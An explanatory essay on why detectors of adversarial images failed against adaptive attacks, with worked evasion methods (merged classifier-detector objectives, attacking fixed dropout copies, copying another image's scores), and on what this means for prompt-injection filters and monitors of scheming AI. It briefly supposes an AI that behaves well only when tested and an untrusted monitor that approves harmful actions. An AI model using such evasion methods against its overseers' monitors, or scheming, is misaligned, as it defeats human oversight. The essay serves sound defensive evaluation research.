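# What broken adversarial-example detectors teach about monitoring AI for scheming

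## Adversarial examples, detectors and monitors: the terms and the question

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Researchers showed the effect in neural networks around 2013 and have been trying to fix it ever since. When attempts to make classifiers label such inputs correctly had little success, many researchers turned to building detectors, which try to identify adversarial inputs and reject them. From 2017 on, many published detectors did well in their inventors' own tests but then failed against attackers who knew how they worked.

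AI developers now rely on similarly built components for other jobs. Filters check the text a language model reads for hostile instructions. Monitors score an AI system's actions for signs that it is working against the people who run it. It is an open question how far the image detectors' record applies to these filters and monitors.

### From classifying to detecting

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a tabby cat that a state-of-the-art classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. Carlini then shows a second picture that looks identical to a human, and the same classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini admits that nobody has a motive to pass off cats as guacamole, but people were bothered that a model could be accurate on ordinary photographs and wildly wrong on images almost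 identical to them.

Finding the second picture takes no special insight, because the attacker can adapt the procedure used to train the network. Developers train a network by adjusting its weights step by step along the gradient (the direction of steepest change) to reduce its error on the training images. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the pixels instead, so that the error increases.

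Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, formally define an adversarial example as an image $x'$ that is close to a natural image $x$ but has $C(x') \neq C(x)$, where $C(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives to $x$. The example is targeted if the attacker chose in advance which wrong label the classifier would give. Closeness is measured by the distortion, which is the size of the change from $x$ to $x'$. The usual measures are the number of pixels changed ($L_0$), the Euclidean length of the change ($L_2$) and the largest change to any single pixel ($L_\infty$).

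*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why an invisible change can be enough to fool a network. It starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every input shifts by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. If there are $n$ inputs and the average size of a weight is $m$, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$. The change to each pixel stays at $\epsilon$ however large the picture is, but the change to the total grows with $n$, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same method to work. A one-step attack based on this idea made one network misclassify 89.4% of altered handwritten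 digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, though people could still read the digits easily.

An obvious defence is to train the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this, the error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so this figure overstates the protection. A little over two years later, in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), Goodfellow and others counted only two methods, including this one, that had given significant protection, and wrote that an attacker with more computing power could easily break both. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still describe robustness to small perturbations as largely unsolved.

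Detection looked like a way around the difficulty. A detector only has to flag that something is wrong with a picture, without working out that it shows a cat, and the system can then decline to answer. This assumes that adversarial images carry some trace that natural images lack, perhaps an odd statistical pattern in the pixels or in the network's inner layers. Carlini and Wagner tested this assumption.

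### What the attacker knows

Whether a detector works depends on whom it is supposed to stop. Security researchers describe that attacker in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, no classifier is robust to an attacker who may repaint the whole picture. An attacker facing an image detector wants the classifier to mislabel an image without the detector flagging it, and can distort the image only slightly. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three such attackers by what they know.

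The *zero-knowledge* attacker does not know there is a detector. This attacker creates adversarial examples against the classifier alone, and the detector passes the test if it flags them.

The *limited-knowledge* attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but not its parameters or exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data, develop an attack that fools the substitute, and try it on the real detector. This works surprisingly often because an input that fools one model frequently fools another trained on different data, a property called transferability.

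The *perfect-knowledge* attacker has full access to the classifier and the detector, including their parameters, and searches for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector doesn't flag. This is called white-box access.

A detector that withstands an attacker with perfect knowledge should in principle withstand the others too, but a failed white-box attack may only mean that the search was poor. OpenAI's post illustrates this by imagining a classifier that reports only its top label and hides its probabilities. Small changes to an image now usually leave the output unchanged, so the attacker has no useful gradient to follow. But every image that fooled the classifier before still fools it, and the attacker can often find such images by using a substitute model with a usable gradient.

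This is why the literature emphasises adaptive attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack after the defence is fixed, using knowledge of how it works. A static test runs the defence against a fixed set of attacks that were not designed to target it. Carlini and colleagues consider static results to be of very limited use and see no justification for studying the zero-knowledge attacker as a threat model. The 2017 paper included that attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against it. Its authors later regretted not making this explicit, because others were citing the paper to support the weaker test.

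Few real attackers have a copy of the detector's weights, but the reason for assuming that they do goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. The second rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, requires that the system stay secure even if the enemy learns its design; only the key has to remain secret. Designs leak, and replacing one that a whole army uses takes far longer than changing a key, which a clerk can do in minutes.

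Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning but allow some secrets. A defender may keep information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for every input meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the output they expected from the one they got.

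A second argument for assuming a strong attacker holds even where no human enemy exists. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish this system from a perfect one. Someone deliberately looking for a failure might find one in an afternoon. If a capable, well-informed person searches hard and finds nothing, that is decent evidence that the system won't fail by accident either.

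A detector that stops only careless attackers still has some value. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that layered and partly secret defences have clearly protected users of language models from harmful content, but they object that secrecy also keeps outsiders from measuring how much protection these defences provide.

### Counting errors when attacks are rare

Two numbers describe a detector's performance. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Most detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold that the operator picks. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs, so either rate means little without the other.

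When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its error rates are low. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 actions are harmful. A detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag about 90 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

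Whoever reviews the flags finds 90 harmful actions among about 10,000 harmless ones, or one real case in every 112 flags. In general, if a share $p$ of all actions is harmful, and the true and false positive rates are $T$ and $F$, the chance that a flagged action is harmful is

$$\frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}.$$

With $p$ at one in ten thousand, the share of flags that are real cases depends mainly on the false positive rate $F$. Raising the true positive rate from 90% to 100% lifts that share only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half of the flags to be real, $F$ would have to drop to about 0.009%. Accuracy is a misleading measure here because a detector that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time.

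The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking the rarity of what one is testing for. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines this mistake in software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion, a third of its alarms would be false at a false positive rate of one in 100,000, and about 98% would be false at one in 1,000. There were no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so Axelsson drew on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most people stop believing an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

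Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a detector report at least its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. That is a sensible way to compare detectors. But as the table shows, a 1% false positive rate is far too high for a system in which a person has to look at every flag, though it is more tolerable if a flag only triggers a quick second check.

The false positive rate depends on ordinary users, who aren't trying to change it, but the true positive rate depends on who made the attacks. If a detector catches 90% of the attacks in a test collection, an attacker can learn to produce only the kind it misses, and its true positive rate on that attacker's inputs will be zero.

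### Prompt injection, scheming and monitors

Prompt injection is text planted in material that a language model reads, meant to make the model follow the planter's instructions instead of its user's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022 and attributes the problem to the lack of an enforced security boundary between instructions and data in current models. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks), the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tools' output all enter one context, where untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

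An injection filter is a classifier that checks text entering a language model and blocks any it labels as a prompt injection. Detectors of adversarial examples were supposed to do roughly the same for image classifiers.

Filters for prompt injection also face the base-rate problem. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. A filter with the error rates of the example above would catch about 8,700 of those pages and block about 12 million clean ones. The count is probably too low, because the search used 3,963 known phrasings and would have missed anything worded differently. The rate will also vary between agents, since someone who wants to hijack a particular company's email assistant will write to that company. But a filter for general browsing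 has to work when injections are about this rare.

An AI is scheming when it covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. In this case, the attacker would be the AI itself. A scheming AI that behaves well whenever it expects a test would be hard to detect by testing.

A monitor is a model or classifier that scores another AI's actions, reasoning or internal states for signs of harm. Developers can use the score to block an action or call in a person.

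A model is trusted if its developers are confident that it is not scheming, and untrusted if they cannot rule that out. Trusted models are usually weaker than untrusted ones. This matters for monitoring because a trusted monitor may be too weak to understand what a strong model is doing, while an untrusted monitor might itself be scheming and approve harmful actions.

### Does one failure predict the others?

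Image detectors, injection filters and most monitors are learned classifiers that something may be trying to evade. Does the failure of one kind predict the failure of the others?

Some researchers have already made this connection. Carlini gave the talk with the cat as a warning to people working on AI alignment. Rando and colleagues discuss methods that look for signs of bad behaviour in a language model's internal representations. They point out that similar methods once seemed to detect adversarial images, until newer attacks evaded them.

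The answer depends on why the image detectors failed. If the cause is something general about learned classifiers, such as blind spots that a determined search will find, then filters and monitors should have the same weakness. But attackers in the image literature also had unusual advantages. They could change any pixel by a small amount, follow a gradient, and make as many attempts as they liked in private. A person writing a prompt injection has to work in whole words, but can change any number of them. A scheming model may know a lot about the monitor but get very few tries before someone notices.

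## Ten image detectors broken in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested the ten defences described in the first seven papers that proposed ways to detect adversarial images. They found a way past all ten, though one made attacks considerably harder. Six did much worse than their inventors had believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was in use.

The study used two standard collections of pictures. MNIST consists of 70,000 handwritten digits in greyscale, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object such as trucks and aeroplanes. The undefended networks in the study labelled 99.4% of the digits correctly but only 91.5% of the photographs, which are harder to classify.

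Carlini and Wagner wrote their own versions of seven of the ten defences because the inventors had not released their code. This leaves some doubt about whether the original designs were broken too. But four of the inventors discussed their defences with Carlini and Wagner, and most of the copies did well against the weak attacks used in the original papers. Two of these attacks come up repeatedly. They are the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues and the saliency-map attack, which makes large changes to the few pixels that most affect the classifier's answer.

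### One function for the attacker to optimise

Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack that they had published earlier. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $t$, it searches for the image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the raw score that the network gives to label $i$, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The first term keeps the change small. The second term falls as the target label's score rises relative to the highest score among the other labels, and stops falling once the target's lead reaches $\kappa$. With $\kappa$ at zero, the wrong label scores only just above the others. A larger $\kappa$ gives a more confident mistake, which requires more distortion but is more likely to fool other networks too.

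The constant $c$ sets how much distortion the attacker will accept for progress towards the wrong label, and the attacker finds a good value by trial. If $c$ is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its correct label. If it is too large, the image changes more than it needs to. A good value exists only if $\ell$ changes at a fairly steady rate during the search, as it does when computed from raw scores. Probabilities can stay almost flat over long stretches and then jump, so if $\ell$ is computed from them, no single value of $c$ suits the whole search.

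To get past a detector, the attacker has to fool two networks with the same image. Carlini and Wagner's solution was to merge the two into one function. Suppose the classifier has $N$ labels and raw scores $Z_F$, and the detector gives a number $Z_D$ that is positive for images it flags and negative for images it passes. The combined function $G$ has $N+1$ labels. The first $N$ keep the classifier's own scores, and the last, which means "adversarial", gets the highest of those scores multiplied by one plus the detector's output:

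$$G_{N+1}(x) = \big(1 + Z_D(x)\big)\, \max_{1\le k\le N} Z_{F,k}(x).$$

Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a truck to be classified as "dog", and has already raised the score for "dog" to 8, the highest of the ten. If the detector's output is 0.5, the eleventh score is 1.5 × 8 = 12, and $G$ labels the image "adversarial". If further small changes bring the detector's output down to −0.25, the eleventh score drops to 6, and $G$ labels the image "dog". Any image that $G$ labels "dog" has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector. The attacker can run the ordinary attack on $G$ as if it were an undefended network with eleven labels.

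### A second neural network

Three of the defences trained a neural network to detect adversarial images. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, generated adversarial versions of the training images and retrained the classifier to put them in an extra class. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to tell adversarial images from clean ones, with over 99% accuracy.

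Carlini and Wagner trained both defences on images from their own attack and tested them on MNIST. When the attacker was unaware of the defence, the extra label caught 98.5% of the adversarial digits, and the network labelled half of the remainder correctly. Gong's detector caught 98%. Then Carlini and Wagner attacked with full knowledge and succeeded every time against both. The extra label didn't even require the combined function, since it was already part of the network they were attacking. The average distortion rose by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26 for the extra label and to 2.31 for Gong's detector. (If pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, turning four black pixels white is a distortion of 2.)

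Keeping the weights secret hardly helped either. Carlini and Wagner split the training images in half, trained one defended network on each half, attacked the first network and tried the resulting images on the second. The images worked 98% of the time, with an average distortion of 5.3. The same procedure on undefended networks had the same success rate, with an average distortion of 5.1.

Neither method worked on CIFAR-10, though neither group had claimed that it did. The detectors had to flag 40% of clean photographs to catch 70% of adversarial ones, even when the attacker was unaware of the detector.

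Grosse and colleagues had themselves reported that when they trained the extra label only on images from the one-step attack, it caught less than 10% of the images from the saliency-map attack. Training on the saliency-map attack carried over to the one-step attack much better. A network trained this way learns what the output of a particular attack looks like, so how well it detects another attack depends on how similar the two are.

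In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached their detector to a middle layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, so that it could use the features the classifier had already extracted instead of raw pixels. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector, and their version caught 99% of the images from the two weak attacks. On the strong attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean photographs. They found the detector difficult to train and very sensitive to the training settings, so more tuning might have improved these results.

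An attacker with full knowledge used the combined function $G$ to defeat the detector completely, with 34% more distortion, and the altered photographs still looked identical to the originals. Keeping the detector's weights secret probably wouldn't have helped much. An attacker without them could build images against a substitute detector, and 84% of those images also passed the real one. With 28% more distortion, 98% did.

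Carlini and Wagner rank the detectors that use a second network as the least effective of the ten. They reason that adversarial examples can fool one neural network, so it makes sense that they can fool two.

### Principal components and the border of the digits

Principal component analysis represents each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much their weights vary across the training images. The first patterns account for most of the differences between images, and the weights of the last ones hardly vary. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) noticed that adversarial images have unusually large weights on the last patterns, and used the variance of those weights to detect them.

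On MNIST, this perfectly separated adversarial digits from clean ones. After the one-step attack, every altered digit was more than ten billion standard deviations from the average for clean digits.

Carlini and Wagner traced this suspicious number to the way MNIST's makers had prepared the images. Each digit is centred in a larger frame, so the pixels around the border are almost always exactly zero. The last principal components consist mainly of these border pixels, and the last 74 of the 784 account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector used roughly the last 85 and divided each weight by its usual spread. When that spread is practically zero, even a faint grey in a corner produces an enormous score. The detector was picking up the grey that typical attacks leave on the border.

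The apparent mark of an adversarial image was therefore a quirk of the data set, and an attacker who knows about it can leave the border unchanged. CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, and when Carlini and Wagner repeated the analysis on them, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural photographs. Hendrycks and Gimpel had used a different attack on CIFAR-10, and their detector scored a randomly chosen adversarial photograph higher than a randomly chosen clean one 92.8% of the time. It seems to have detected something specific to that attack rather than a property that adversarial images share.

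If adversarial changes really depended on the last components, a defender could discard them. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) did this in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* by training classifiers on only the first components. The result is a hardened classifier rather than a detector, because it never rejects an input. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such networks, which kept between 9 and 784 components. The most robust kept 25, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the one that kept all 784.

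The threefold gain was only over other networks that were not convolutional. Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, scan the picture with small filters for local features, and discarding components destroys the spatial layout they rely on. Carlini and Wagner found that even the most robust of the 26 networks was less accurate and easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defence. They then turned the reduced images back into pixels and trained a convolutional network on those, but it was no more robust than one trained on the original pictures. The attack images in these tests altered only the first components, so they also passed Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector.

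Li and Li had already identified the problem with relying on the last components in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016). They applied the analysis to a hidden layer of a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A detector based on the last components was over 99% accurate, but they dropped it because those components contribute almost nothing to the classification. An attacker who knew about the detector could therefore erase the traces with little effect on the classification.

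Li and Li instead proposed a cascade of simple classifiers, one for each convolutional layer. Each classifier examines statistics such as extreme values and percentiles, and an image has to pass every stage. These statistics don't provide a usable gradient, so Li and Li expected the cascade to stop attackers who rely on gradients.

The cascade failed even against an attacker who was unaware of it. Its first stage caught 62% of adversarial digits but also flagged 37% of clean ones. False alarms accumulate across stages, so if five stages each flagged 37% of clean images independently, together they would reject 90% of them. The full cascades rejected 92% of clean digits and 98% of clean photographs. Carlini and Wagner didn't repeat this test on ImageNet, but they point to work showing that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack, so the cascade would probably have failed there too.

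### Comparing distributions

Grosse and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that detection should be possible. They reasoned that adversarial images must follow a different distribution from the training images, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. A good enough statistical test must therefore detect the difference, given a large enough batch of images.

They used a test called maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two sets of images are, then shuffles images between the sets many times and measures again. If the shuffled sets are hardly ever as far apart as the original ones, the original sets probably come from different distributions. The test needed a batch of only 50 images to detect the one-step attack on MNIST, and 100 to detect the saliency-map attack. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, it found no difference in batches of 100 MNIST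 digits, or in all 10,000 photographs of the CIFAR-10 test set.

The theoretical argument may still be correct. It implies that a difference exists, but it sets no limit on how many images a test needs to detect the difference, and an attacker can choose images that make it smaller. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests won't detect adversarial examples without significant modification. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one test applied to raw pixels, even if the test is one of the most powerful of its kind.

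Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, made their comparison in the classifier's last hidden layer. They assumed that natural images occupy a small region of the space of all possible images and that an adversarial change pushes an image out of it. For an image $x$ that the classifier labels $t$, they measured how crowded its neighbourhood is:

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

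$X_t$ is the set of training images with label $t$, $\phi$ is the output of the last hidden layer, and $\sigma$ sets how close a neighbour must be to count. The detector flags an image if few training images with the same label lie near it.

Feinman and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that changes as few pixels as possible. As they had predicted, the adversarial image had a lower density than the original in 92.4% of cases. Carlini and Wagner instead used the version that minimises Euclidean distance from the original, and the adversarial image had a higher density 80% of the time. An attacker using that version would usually have produced images that scored as more natural than the originals, even without knowing about the detector.

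The detector did work on MNIST as long as the attacker was unaware of it. To get past it, Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial digit and then continued the search with a penalty added to the objective:

$$\ell_2(x')=\max\big(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x')-\epsilon,\ 0\big).$$

They set $\epsilon$ so that the penalty fell to zero once the image's density was higher than that of half the training images. The attack worked, but the distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin noticing that something is wrong with the picture. The attack succeeded at the same distortion even when the attacker estimated the density from only 5% of the training images, none of which the defender had used.

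### Blurring and randomising

The last two defences alter the image or the network and rely on the adversarial effect being too fragile to survive the change. Li and Li replaced each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it. They admitted that this was overly simplistic, but it raised accuracy on detected adversarial photographs from almost nothing to 73.0% (counting an answer as correct if the right label was in the network's top five). In Carlini and Wagner's tests, blurring undid 80% of the attacks that had only just succeeded. But an attacker who knows about the blur can treat it as another layer at the front of the network. When Carlini and Wagner did this, their attack needed no more distortion than it had without the blur.

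Feinman and colleagues' second detector was the hardest of the ten to beat. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units. If the operator leaves it on after training, the network's output varies from one run to the next. Feinman and colleagues expected the output to be stable for natural images and less so for adversarial ones. With $F_r(x)$ as the list of label probabilities from run $r$, and $L$ runs in total (Carlini and Wagner used 30), the uncertainty is

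$$U(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|^2-\Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|^2.$$

This is the sum of the variances of the probabilities, so it is zero if every run gives the same probabilities. The detector flags an image if $U(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. On MNIST, it caught 96% of the adversarial images from the two weak attacks, with fewer than 1% false positives. When the attacker used the strong attack but was unaware of the defence, the detector caught 75% of adversarial digits and 95% of adversarial photographs.

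Carlini and Wagner first tried the method that had worked before, putting $U(x)-\tau$ into the combined function in place of the detector's output. Any image that beat this function would also have beaten the defence, but the search rarely found one, and the detector still caught 60% of the results. The search struggled because $U$ is calculated from probabilities rather than raw scores, and it changed so unevenly that no value of $c$ worked.

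For the second attempt they dropped $U$ from the objective altogether. They made $K$ copies of the network, each with its own fixed selection of units switched off, and looked for an image that all the copies would mislabel in the same way:

$$\ell'(x')=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell_{Z_j}(x').$$

If enough fixed copies give the same wrong label, a newly randomised copy will almost certainly give it too, and the uncertainty will be low. This objective uses only raw scores, so the search runs smoothly. The search succeeded 98% of the time.

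The defence and the attacker's knowledge of it were the same in both attempts. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first, they could have reported in good faith that the detector caught 60% of attacks designed to evade it.

Feinman and colleagues' own data contained a hint of the attack that worked. When they altered CIFAR-10 photographs well beyond what was needed to cause misclassification, the uncertainty score was higher than for the original photograph in only 4% of cases. Their proposed detector combined this score with the density score, which they relied on to catch such confident mistakes. Carlini and Wagner broke the two scores separately, so their study doesn't show how much distortion is needed to beat both at once.

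Dropout did force attackers to distort images more. The table gives the average distortion a fully informed attacker needed against each defence for which Carlini and Wagner reported a comparable figure.

| Defence | Images | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
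| Network on a middle layer (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Blurring (Li and Li) | MNIST | 2.05 | no increase |
| Density (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Dropout raised the distortion needed to attack successfully on CIFAR-10 about fivefold. Carlini and Wagner call it the only defence of the ten that they did not completely break, and they considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work. They explain that the attacker can't know which units will be off when the image arrives, so the image has to fool networks the attacker has never seen. Randomisation therefore removes most of the advantage of knowing everything about the system, because the task becomes nearly the same as attacking without access to the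 weights, which takes about four times the usual distortion on CIFAR-10.

Even with changes five times as large, the altered CIFAR-10 photographs looked identical to the originals, because undefended CIFAR-10 networks can be fooled by tiny changes. Undefended MNIST networks take larger changes to fool, so less than doubling them brought them close to what people can see. The density detector, one of the two best defences on MNIST digits, was useless on photographs. Carlini and Wagner therefore urge authors not to rely on MNIST alone.

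### The inventors' own adaptive attacks

In five of the seven papers, the inventors had considered attackers who know the defence and had tested against them in some way.

Gong and colleagues reported that their detector was robust to a second round of attack and that adversarial images were difficult to disguise. Grosse and colleagues tested attackers who switched to a different algorithm or prepared their images on a substitute network, but these attackers still used only the two weak algorithms. They later added a footnote conceding that stronger, optimisation-based attacks beat their method, though those attacks needed more computation. Bhagoji and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's attack with full knowledge of the defence. They found that fooling the network on 90% of digits took a distortion of 2.16 instead of 1.5, and said that this did not solve the problem. Their measurements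 were sound, but they did not compare their results with a better undefended network.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to make adversarial images whose late components had a normal variance, by adding a steep penalty to the search for straying more than one standard deviation from the average. The search produced no adversarial digits and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 photographs they tried. The border pixels probably explain the failure on MNIST, because even a tiny change to one of them would increase the penalty enormously. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout failed for a similar reason, because the uncertainty score was uneven. Hendrycks and Gimpel did warn that future attacks might bypass their detectors completely.

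Metzen and colleagues went furthest in testing their own detector, and they broke it before anyone else did. They built an attack in which each step changed the image to fool both the classifier and the detector, and they varied the weight given to each. At the settings that worked best for the attacker, the detector's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the classifier got fewer than 30% of the images right. They then trained a new detector against this attack, generating fresh adversarial images throughout the training, and its accuracy stayed above 70% at every setting.

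Carlini and Wagner describe training their copy the same way as Gong's detector, without this hardening step, so the hardened version was apparently not among the ten they broke. That version scored 70% against an attack that could change each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255. Even taken at face value, 70% accuracy on a test where guessing gets 50% would be of little use in a system where almost every input is harmless.

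## Nine detectors broken in 2020 and 2021, and what has been tried since

After 2017, researchers increasingly attacked their own new defences before publishing them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) put the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The trend is clear, although the 2017 figure is a little low, since Metzen and colleagues ran a serious adaptive attack that year.

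Defences against adversarial examples were still not much better in 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent ones from three leading machine-learning conferences, aiming for variety, and got past all of them. They reported on every defence they picked, and the developers of twelve confirmed the results. Five of the thirteen include a step that detects and rejects suspicious inputs.

Most of the attacks on these five use a search called projected gradient descent. The attacker first fixes a limit on distortion, typically 8 brightness levels out of 255 for each pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each step then moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that the gradient favours, and pulls back any pixel that has gone over the limit:

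$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_i))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $L$ is the loss function, which the attacker chooses to measure the attack's progress. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that works, whereas this attack searches for the most damaging change within the limit. If $L$ measures the wrong thing, the search can run perfectly and still produce nothing useful. Several of the inventors' own adaptive attacks failed this way.

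### Predictions that survive noise

In *The Odds Are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed in 2019 to add random noise to a picture and measure how the classifier's scores react. They assumed that noise would hardly affect the scores of a natural picture but would upset those of an adversarial one. Let $z(x)_i$ be the raw score for label $i$, and let $y$ be the label with the highest score. For every other label $i$, the detector computes

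$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i-z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1}+\underbrace{z(x)_y-z(x)_i}_{s_2},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\delta$ is the average over many draws of the noise $\delta$. The term $s_2$ is the lead of $y$ over $i$ without noise, and $s_1$ is minus the average lead that remains with noise. Their sum is therefore the part of the lead that noise destroys, and the detector flags the picture if this is too large for any label.

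Suppose the threshold is 5. A natural photograph of a truck might have a lead of 10 that noise cuts to 8, a drop of 2. Projected gradient descent keeps raising the wrong label's score for as long as it runs, so it might produce a lead of 40 that noise cuts to 15, a drop of 25. Carlini and Wagner's attack, at its usual setting, stops when the wrong label is barely ahead. Its lead might be 0.1, and noise might put "truck" back in front by 8, a drop of 8.1. Both drops exceed 5, so the detector catches both attacks, the first because the wrong label's lead is too large and the second because noise reverses it too easily.

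Roth and colleagues did try an adaptive attack. At each step they averaged the gradient over many draws of the noise, so that the wrong label would hold up when the detector added noise. This made the mistakes less fragile, but the search still drove the lead abnormally high. They claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8 brightness levels.

An attack that beats this detector has to produce mistakes that are neither more confident nor more fragile than the classifier's correct answers. Tramèr and colleagues achieved this by copying. They took a natural photograph $x_t$ of another class, say a dog, and altered the truck until its raw scores matched the dog's, by minimising

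$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the resulting pictures. A version of the detector that takes much more computation, because it uses ten kinds of noise and runs the classifier thousands of times per picture, caught only 10%. (Ten tests raise more false alarms than one, so each has to be set to flag fewer pictures.) When the attackers also averaged over the noise while copying the scores, the detection rate fell to 0%, and the detector flagged natural pictures more often than adversarial ones.

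Roth and colleagues had used the same averaging technique, but with a loss function that kept rewarding higher confidence. Hosseini and colleagues independently found a very similar attack. Copying one picture's scores onto another may not work if the underlying classifier has had adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels), because such a classifier's scores are hard to control that precisely. Tramèr and colleagues did not test the detector with such a classifier.

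### Four goals in one sum

In 2019, Hu and colleagues published a detector under the subtitle *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*. The weakness is that a tiny change can make an undefended classifier mislabel almost any natural picture, so they treated being easy to mislabel as a sign that a picture is natural. Their detector flags a picture if gradient descent needs too many steps to change the label, which happens when the classifier is very confident in a mistake. It also flags a picture if noise changes the classifier's probabilities too much, which happens when the mistake is fragile.

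To attack their own detector, they added up four terms:

$$L=\lambda L_1+L_2+L_3+L_4.$$

$L_1$ is for fooling the classifier and $L_2$ is for stability under noise. $L_3$ and $L_4$ are for making an image whose label would change after one more gradient step. Tramèr and colleagues thought a search was unlikely to satisfy all four at once. Balancing even two terms is often difficult, and here only $L_1$ had an adjustable weight. They suspected that it outweighed the other three.

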